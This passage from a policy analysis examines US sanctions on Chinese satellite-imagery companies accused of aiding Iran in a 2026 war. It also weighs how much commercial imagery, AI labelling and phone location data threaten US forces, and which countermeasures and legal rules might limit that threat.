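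The May targets did not include Jing'an Technology, the other company in the Post's article, or Emposat, whose ground stations the IRGC reportedly used to control its satellite. The leaked documents linked Emposat to the Iranian military much more directly than anything the State Department published about MizarVision. The department hasn't explained the omission. It may have doubted that Emposat knew who was using its stations, or it may have planned to target the company later.

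### How the companies and Beijing responded

Beijing condemned the sanctions, and its foreign ministry and embassy in Washington denied that the state had any connection with what Earth Eye and Chang Guang were accused of doing, according to China in Space, citing Reuters.

Under rules from 2021, China's commerce ministry can forbid Chinese companies to comply with sanctions and other foreign measures that it considers unjustified. China in Space writes that companies had recently ignored American oil sanctions under these rules, and that they might also ignore the sanctions on the satellite companies. A Chinese supplier with no American business could then keep supplying them. But a Chinese bank that needs access to dollars could get into trouble with Washington for serving MizarVision, or with Beijing for refusing to.

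MizarVision treated the sanctions as publicity, even using the notice in a job advertisement. China in Space reported that in the days after the announcement, both MizarVision and Chang Guang communicated publicly as though nothing had happened. Their public defiance doesn't show whether either company had lost suppliers, customers or bank accounts. Nobody seems to have published a count of MizarVision's posts before and after May, which would at least show whether it was publishing less.

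Chang Guang's history is a better guide to what such sanctions can achieve. The United States first sanctioned the company on 12 December 2023, under an order concerning Russia, but it kept launching satellites. The State Department now says it has supplied images to the Houthis for attacks on American forces and collected others for Iran. If those accusations are true, more than two years of sanctions did not stop the company from working for US adversaries. The Hudson Institute sees the Iran case as part of a longer pattern, and says Chinese commercial satellite companies had also supported the Russian mercenary group Wagner in Ukraine.

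The new sanctions added little because Chang Guang's assets were already frozen. OFAC amended the company's existing entry to add the new legal authority, according to RegAlert's *Non-Proliferation and Iran-related Designations and Designations Updates* (2026), an automated summary of the notice. As a result, Chang Guang would stay on the list even if Washington lifted its sanctions over Russia as part of a peace deal.

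Chang Guang is also hard to hurt in this way because a provincial government helped found it, its customers include the Chinese state, and it can launch from China. MizarVision is smaller and owns no satellites, so losing a foreign supplier could matter more to it.

### Two summits and the later sanctions

The May announcement came only days before Trump travelled to China, according to *US sanctions three Chinese satellite companies for aiding Iran*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Index.vn. The administration was willing to name Chinese companies just before a summit, perhaps to put pressure on Beijing. The timing could also reflect the pace of its wider sanctions campaign against Iran, called "Economic Fury", which had produced another round of sanctions shortly before.

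It did not do so again after the 17 July attack in Jordan ten weeks later, even though US officials said Iran had obtained images of the base from Chinese entities. On 24 August the administration began a new campaign, "Operation Economic Outcast". The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of that date says that an Iranian company, Dadenegar Startup Studio, helped Iran's military with targeting and damage assessment during Operation Epic Fury, and that it used commercial Chinese satellite images for some of this work.

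That claim is more specific than any the department made in May, because it identifies a user inside Iran and the purpose of the images. The department also described Dadenegar as involved in "the procurement of sensitive imagery", which sounds more like ordering images than copying them from MizarVision's posts. But it did not name a Chinese supplier or a particular strike.

The same campaign extended US sanctions to five more sectors of Iran's economy, including technology, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's briefing *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026). This may give the US government another way to punish a foreign company that sells images to an Iranian technology firm, without having to link the sale to arms.

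Xi Jinping was due at the White House on 24 September, exactly a month after the August sanctions. Trump had told his staff that he wanted to keep good relations with China, according to Ynetnews, citing the Wall Street Journal. The same officials complained that Beijing had ignored months of warnings about the images. The administration may have avoided naming another Chinese supplier to protect the visit. It may also have been unable to name one without revealing how it knew. Two days before the meeting, the House Select Committee on China (2026) released a video about China's support for Iran, including the use of satellite images to strike American troops.

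Neither summit seems to have produced a Chinese promise to restrain the satellite companies. On 30 September, The Insider's *U.S. levies sanctions on suppliers to Iran’s defense industry* (2026) reported further American sanctions over the purchase of weapons and components for Iran's defence ministry. There is no sign that Washington has since put MizarVision under separate export controls, or that Congress has passed a law aimed at companies like it.

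The State Department writes that sanctions are meant to change behaviour, not to punish. If the officials are right about the images of the Jordanian base, the May sanctions had failed to do that by July, though the supplier may have been a company that Washington hadn't yet sanctioned.

On 2 December, the Israeli news site NEWSru, citing The New York Times, reported that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the commercial satellite imagery industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. Supporters want the government to have more say over which pictures those companies sell abroad. Such a plan could make it harder for MizarVision to get American images, but it would not apply to Chang Guang's satellites.

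## How serious is the threat to US forces, and what can they do about it?

Tracking with public data is most dangerous for aircraft and air defence batteries at known bases. They move often enough for a recent picture to matter, but stay still long enough for a missile to hit them. New pictures add little danger for buildings, because an enemy can already find those in old pictures. Tracking threatens ships mainly in narrow waters. American forces can move, spread out, build shelters, use decoys and transmit less, but these measures cost money or slow operations, and they can't hide a large base.

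### What can move, and how fast

A picture helps an attacker most if the target is still where the picture shows it. If a target is equally likely to leave in any given hour, the chance depends on the picture's age and on how long such targets usually stay:

chance it is still there = e^(−age of picture ÷ average stay)

The average stays in the table are invented, to show how much the difference matters.

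| Target | Average stay | Picture 6 hours old | 24 hours old | 72 hours old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barracks, fuel depot or fixed radar | Years | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Patriot battery | 5 days | 95% | 82% | 55% |
| Parked tanker aircraft | 12 hours | 61% | 14% | under 1% |
| Ship under way | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Buildings can be very expensive to lose. In *The War Above the War*, a Hudson Institute report, Kasapoğlu notes that Qatar bought an American early-warning radar for $1.1 billion in 2013 and that Iran damaged it with drones costing $20,000 to $60,000 each. The radar cost as much as 18,000 to 55,000 such drones. That ratio overstates Iran's advantage, because the attack damaged at least one of the radar's antenna arrays but didn't necessarily destroy the whole system. Iran also had little need for AI to find the radar, which is huge and never moves.

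The danger to aircraft is greater than the table shows. When one tanker leaves, another may take its parking stand, so an attacker who doesn't need to hit a particular tanker can aim at the most-used stands. Tankers and radar planes are attractive targets because there are few of them and many fighters depend on them.

Losing an air defence battery exposes everything it was protecting. On 28 February MizarVision published the positions of the Patriot batteries around al-Udeid. FlightGlobal suggested that secrecy and deception might still protect bombers and carriers on their way to a war, but questioned whether troops defending a fixed base were ready for near-constant observation.

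A moving ship will have left the spot where it was photographed by the time anyone can use the picture, so pictures endanger it mainly where the coast or a shipping lane limits its route, as in the Strait of Hormuz.

### Does cheap analysis help weaker states most?

Duveiller argues that AI and commercial satellites are giving many countries a kind of intelligence that only a few powers used to have. A government can now buy satellite pictures without having to buy a satellite, a launch and a network of ground stations. She estimates that buyers can get resolutions of 30 to 50 centimetres and new pictures every few hours, which matches or beats some military systems. AI lets them search the pictures quickly and cheaply. Aleena Saif Ullah, writing in Asia Times, says AI has cut the time between a satellite's pass and a finished intelligence report from days to hours, though she cites no measurements.

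General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in April that almost every country can now get images from space, according to Defense One's *US must adjust to Iran’s use of commercial satellite photos* (2026). The National (2026) quotes him as saying that even countries without strong space programmes can buy images and satellite communications. Iran's experience in the war supports his point. US forces wrecked its space command in the first days and later announced "space superiority", yet Iran kept obtaining images. But Whiting was describing the market for images and communications, and his remarks don't show that AI labels made a difference.

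A more sceptical view is that the images and missiles matter, but the labels add little for a state with its own analysts. Hu Bo judged that MizarVision's pre-war pictures were ordinary Western commercial images, which gives this view some support, and Pekingnology called the truth about them "boring". According to Ynetnews, analysts and former officials cautioned that Chinese images were probably only one part of Iran's intelligence, because Iran also has satellites, agents and Russian help.

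*Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (Sherman, 2026), an article for the legal and security website Lawfare, gives another reason. Justin Sherman, who runs a research firm in Washington, points out that besides access to data, a user needs money, storage, computing power, background knowledge and a disciplined way of turning data into decisions. He counts Iran among the states best placed to do this. If he is right, Iranian analysts could recognise an E-3 without a label. Sherman doesn't draw that conclusion, and he takes MizarVision's combination of AI and public data seriously.

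For Iran, the sceptical view fits the evidence better. The best-documented cases of Chinese help involve a satellite and unlabelled images, and Iran had enough missiles to make use of them. AI labels would still save Iran's analysts time if they had more images than they could study.

An armed group with accurate missiles but few analysts would gain more from labels. The Houthis may be such a group. Kasapoğlu credits them with the first known successful strike on a ship with a ballistic missile, in February 2024, using weapons of Iranian origin. In April 2025 the State Department accused Chang Guang of supporting Houthi attacks on shipping, but it is not publicly known whether the Houthis had or needed labelled images. Few armed groups have such missiles, and a group without them can do much less with a labelled picture of an airbase.

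### A crisis between the United States and China

The same kind of analysis could also help China's own forces. Ryan Fedasiuk told Cadell and Li (republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer) that the spread of capable private companies will strengthen China's defences and its "ability to contest U.S. forces in a crisis".

China could do far more with such data than Iran can. It has hundreds of satellites and several types of anti-ship ballistic missile. Kasapoğlu describes these missiles as central, in theory, to China's plans against American carriers. To Vima reports that the consulting firm OTH Intelligence Group told a US congressional commission in 2024 that China's military had become better at finding and hitting moving targets, including ships. Chang Guang plans to expand from more than 150 satellites to 300, which would shorten the gaps in coverage when a ship can move unseen.

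Kasapoğlu sees Iran's attacks on radars, tankers and satellite terminals as a possible preview of a war over Taiwan. He also thinks Houthi attacks in the Red Sea probably gave China useful data on how American ships defend themselves. Another article in Asia Times cites the scholar Nadia Helmy, who argues that China is using the Iran war to study Western weapons and radar signatures. These inferences about what China would want to learn are plausible, but neither writer shows what it has learned.

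The sceptical argument about Iran applies even more strongly to China, because the PLA has its own satellites and analysts and so needs MizarVision's labels less than Iran does. Private companies could still add spare capacity, more frequent pictures and an archive of how American forces behave in peacetime. Extra satellites would also make it harder for an enemy to cut off China's imagery. *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), by the legal scholar Raoul Cardellini Leipertz in Articles of War, notes that destroying one satellite in a large group may bring little military advantage.

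Publishing pictures of US forces could matter even before fighting starts. On 26 February MizarVision posted pictures of American fighters, tankers and transports on Diego Garcia, while the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, was refusing to let the United States launch its strikes from there. FlightGlobal reports that he gave way on 1 March under pressure from President Trump, and nothing suggests that the pictures influenced him. But in a crisis over Taiwan, similar pictures could embarrass an Asian government that was quietly hosting American aircraft, or spoil a deployment that depended on surprise.

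Good tracking would probably be more dangerous in such a crisis than in the war with Iran, because China has the weapons to exploit it on a much larger scale. But Fedasiuk's claim about private companies is a forecast, and the posts about Iran are weak evidence for it. They mostly show large aircraft at known bases, whereas the hard part in the Pacific would be following ships and mobile launchers while their crews try to hide them.

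### Phones and data brokers

An enemy can buy phone location data as well as satellite pictures. Many phone apps collect a device's position along with an identifier that advertisers use to recognise it. Companies called data brokers gather these records and sell them, often with little checking of the buyer. If dozens of phones are in the same building on a base every night, the building is probably a barracks, which a photograph of the roof wouldn't reveal.

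On 14 April US Central Command told Congress that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel. Senator Heinrich's office says the reports came during Operation Epic Fury. The command gave no further details, according to Raphael Satter's Reuters report of 28 May.

Sherman thinks the adversary was probably Iran, because it was fighting the war, though he considers China and Russia possible. A later letter released by Senator Wyden's office says Central Command had "confirmed" that adversaries used the data to target troops, but the command's own statement said only that it had received reports. No public evidence connects phone data to a particular strike, including the July attack on the housing compound in Jordan, where such data would have been especially useful.

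Sherman argues that weak privacy laws have become a military problem. He writes that America's enemies can use the same data market that Washington tends to see as an advantage for its own spies. He warns that rules designed with hobbyists and petty criminals in mind will fail against states with money and trained analysts. He also wants military planners to stop assuming that an enemy knows only what it has hacked.

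In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office, members of Congress blamed the Pentagon's leaders for not adopting defences that federal cybersecurity experts had recommended. Phone tracking should be easier to prevent than satellite tracking. Commanders can ban phones from sensitive places or make troops turn off location sharing, though this may make it harder for troops to keep in touch with home. They can't give such orders to contractors' families, delivery drivers or local staff, whose phones may also show which buildings are busy. A law against selling location data would protect more people, but it would have to cover foreign brokers too.

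### What American forces can do

On 31 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of the problem that "ultimately we move things around". This works well for aircraft if they move unpredictably and more often than the enemy gets new pictures. Four days before Hegseth spoke, Iran had hit an E-3 that kept returning to the same spot. Moving also uses fuel and crews' time, and an aircraft moving to avoid attack may not be flying its mission.

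Commanders can also spread their forces out so that one missile destroys less. They dispersed personnel early in the war because several bases had become too dangerous to run at normal capacity, according to Small Wars Journal's *The American Military Base* (2026). This may have saved lives, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some of the damage the Post counted may have come after the troops had left. Saif Ullah writes that aircraft were also spread across isolated taxiways. But every extra site needs fuel, spare parts, guards and air defences, and interceptors were already running low. Dispersal also does little to hide forces, because software can search dozens of airfields as easily as one.

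Shelters protect aircraft from fragments and small drones, and hide what is inside. If a shelter has even a thin roof, an enemy with ordinary photographs has to guess whether it is occupied. Experts who reviewed the Post's damage survey thought the United States had left some bases under-protected, and Kasapoğlu wants it to strengthen them, though he gives no price. A large part of the cost comes from the size of the shelters. A KC-135 needs an opening more than 40 metres wide, roughly three times what a fighter needs. A direct hit from a heavy missile could still wreck the shelter. Radars and satellite terminals can't work under a thick concrete roof.

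Decoys make an enemy waste missiles. If ten real aircraft stand among ten convincing fakes, and the enemy can't tell them apart, only half its missiles will go towards real ones. If it can identify five of the fakes, two-thirds of the missiles will. Software that recognises aircraft mainly by shape might confidently label a good fake as real, so AI could make a careless enemy easier to fool. Arms Control Wonk's *Whither the Iranian S-300?*, an article about Iranian air defence launchers, says that an inflatable or wooden decoy looks different from the real thing in a radar image. Better decoys need metal parts, and perhaps heat and radio signals, which make them more expensive. Crews also have to move them, since a plane that never flies will look suspicious after a few weeks of pictures.

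Switching off ADS-B or AIS requires almost no equipment, but it makes collisions more likely where military and civilian traffic mix. Switching off ADS-B would have hindered MizarVision when it followed a patrol plane towards the Abraham Lincoln. Satellites can still photograph a ship that has turned off AIS, and its radar and radio signals also reveal its position. Duveiller describes small satellites from the French company Unseenlabs that can find ships with AIS turned off. They can also locate radars on the ground when they start transmitting. An air defence battery therefore risks revealing its position when it uses its radar, which it usually needs to do its job.

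Limits on selling images are the least effective response. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) notes that the US government cannot control what foreign companies release. To Vima reported that Xrtech, a Dubai company that says it works with a Chinese state-owned satellite operator, advertises images with "no export license delays". Duveiller expects that controls may eventually work only for the sharpest images, which come from a few countries' military satellites. Kasapoğlu would extend sanctions to the brokers, banks, insurers and cloud providers that serve Chinese satellite companies. That might raise Iran's costs, but each new target would cause another dispute with Beijing.

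Proving who supplied a picture is also difficult. When John Moolenaar put pressure on Airbus, the company denied his allegations and told Defense One that his letter contained "many inaccuracies". Limits on pictures also harm the public. Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that delays in releasing genuine pictures left people with less to check AI-made fakes against.

General Chance Saltzman, head of the US Space Force, didn't think giving orders to companies would solve the problem. He wanted war games to include an enemy who buys commercial images, which he said the military had not usually done. Such games would be cheap and would show commanders which of the more expensive measures they need most.

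### Ukraine and the problem of an even rule

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the US government released commercial satellite images of Russian troops to warn European governments. During the war it bought images to share with Ukraine and encouraged companies to publish pictures of Russian operations through the news media, Breaking Defense reports. But by 2026 officials were urging companies to hold back pictures of the war with Iran. David Gauthier, then an official at the US agency that analyses satellite images, had predicted in April 2022 that a conflict in the Middle East "could be very messy" for this reason.

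Publicly available images have hurt Ukraine as well as helped it. Retired US Air Force general David Deptula said officials in Kyiv had asked him to help deny Russia the commercial images it was using to watch Ukrainian forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Sensing Has Become Ubiquitous’*.

A ban on publishing pictures of forces preparing for war would have stopped both MizarVision's posts in February 2026 and the warnings about Russia. An exception for pictures that expose a coming attack would allow both, because the American forces in MizarVision's pictures were about to attack Iran. Many people would say that the Russian invasion was unjustified and the American campaign was justified, but Moscow would dispute the first claim and Tehran the second. So each side would have a reason to exempt itself from a rule that depended on who was in the right.

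Washington wanted to warn its allies, while MizarVision wanted attention and perhaps customers. But motive is a poor basis for a rule, because an enemy can use a picture whatever the reason for publishing it. In January 2020, after Iranian missiles hit an airbase in Iraq that housed American troops, news organisations used Planet's same-day pictures to judge the missiles' accuracy, and Iran could do the same.

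Existing law offers a better distinction, under which civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in fighting. To count as direct participation under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and support one side against the other. Leipertz writes that publishing to the general public will often fall outside this test, but sending intelligence for a specific attack may meet it. MizarVision's public posts would then probably be lawful civilian activity, while a company that photographed a base on request before a strike could be taking a direct part in the fighting.

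American companies would have to accept the same test when they supply pictures for American or Ukrainian strikes. The United States takes a broader view than the Red Cross of what counts as direct participation in hostilities, so other countries could apply that broader standard to contractors such as Planet and Vantor.

A short delay on pictures of movable military equipment could also apply to everyone. Russia's build-up lasted for months, so a two-day delay wouldn't have hidden it from Europe. The same delay would have kept MizarVision's last pre-war pictures of F-22s off the internet until after the first strikes. Journalists would still get evidence of damaged buildings, provided the rule didn't cover buildings.

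Getting governments to agree would be much harder. Saif Ullah notes that no treaty covers private companies' military use of commercial images, and that a useful one would have to include China. Washington hasn't always been even-handed itself. The Space Review points out that it has restricted American companies' sales of high-resolution images of Israel. That protected one ally instead of setting a general standard.

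Leipertz suggests that governments write wartime conditions into satellite companies' licences rather than leave such decisions to the companies. The Outer Space Treaty already requires states to authorise and supervise private satellite operators, so Beijing could impose a delay on Chang Guang, just as Washington could on Planet. MizarVision would need a separate rule because it operates no satellites.
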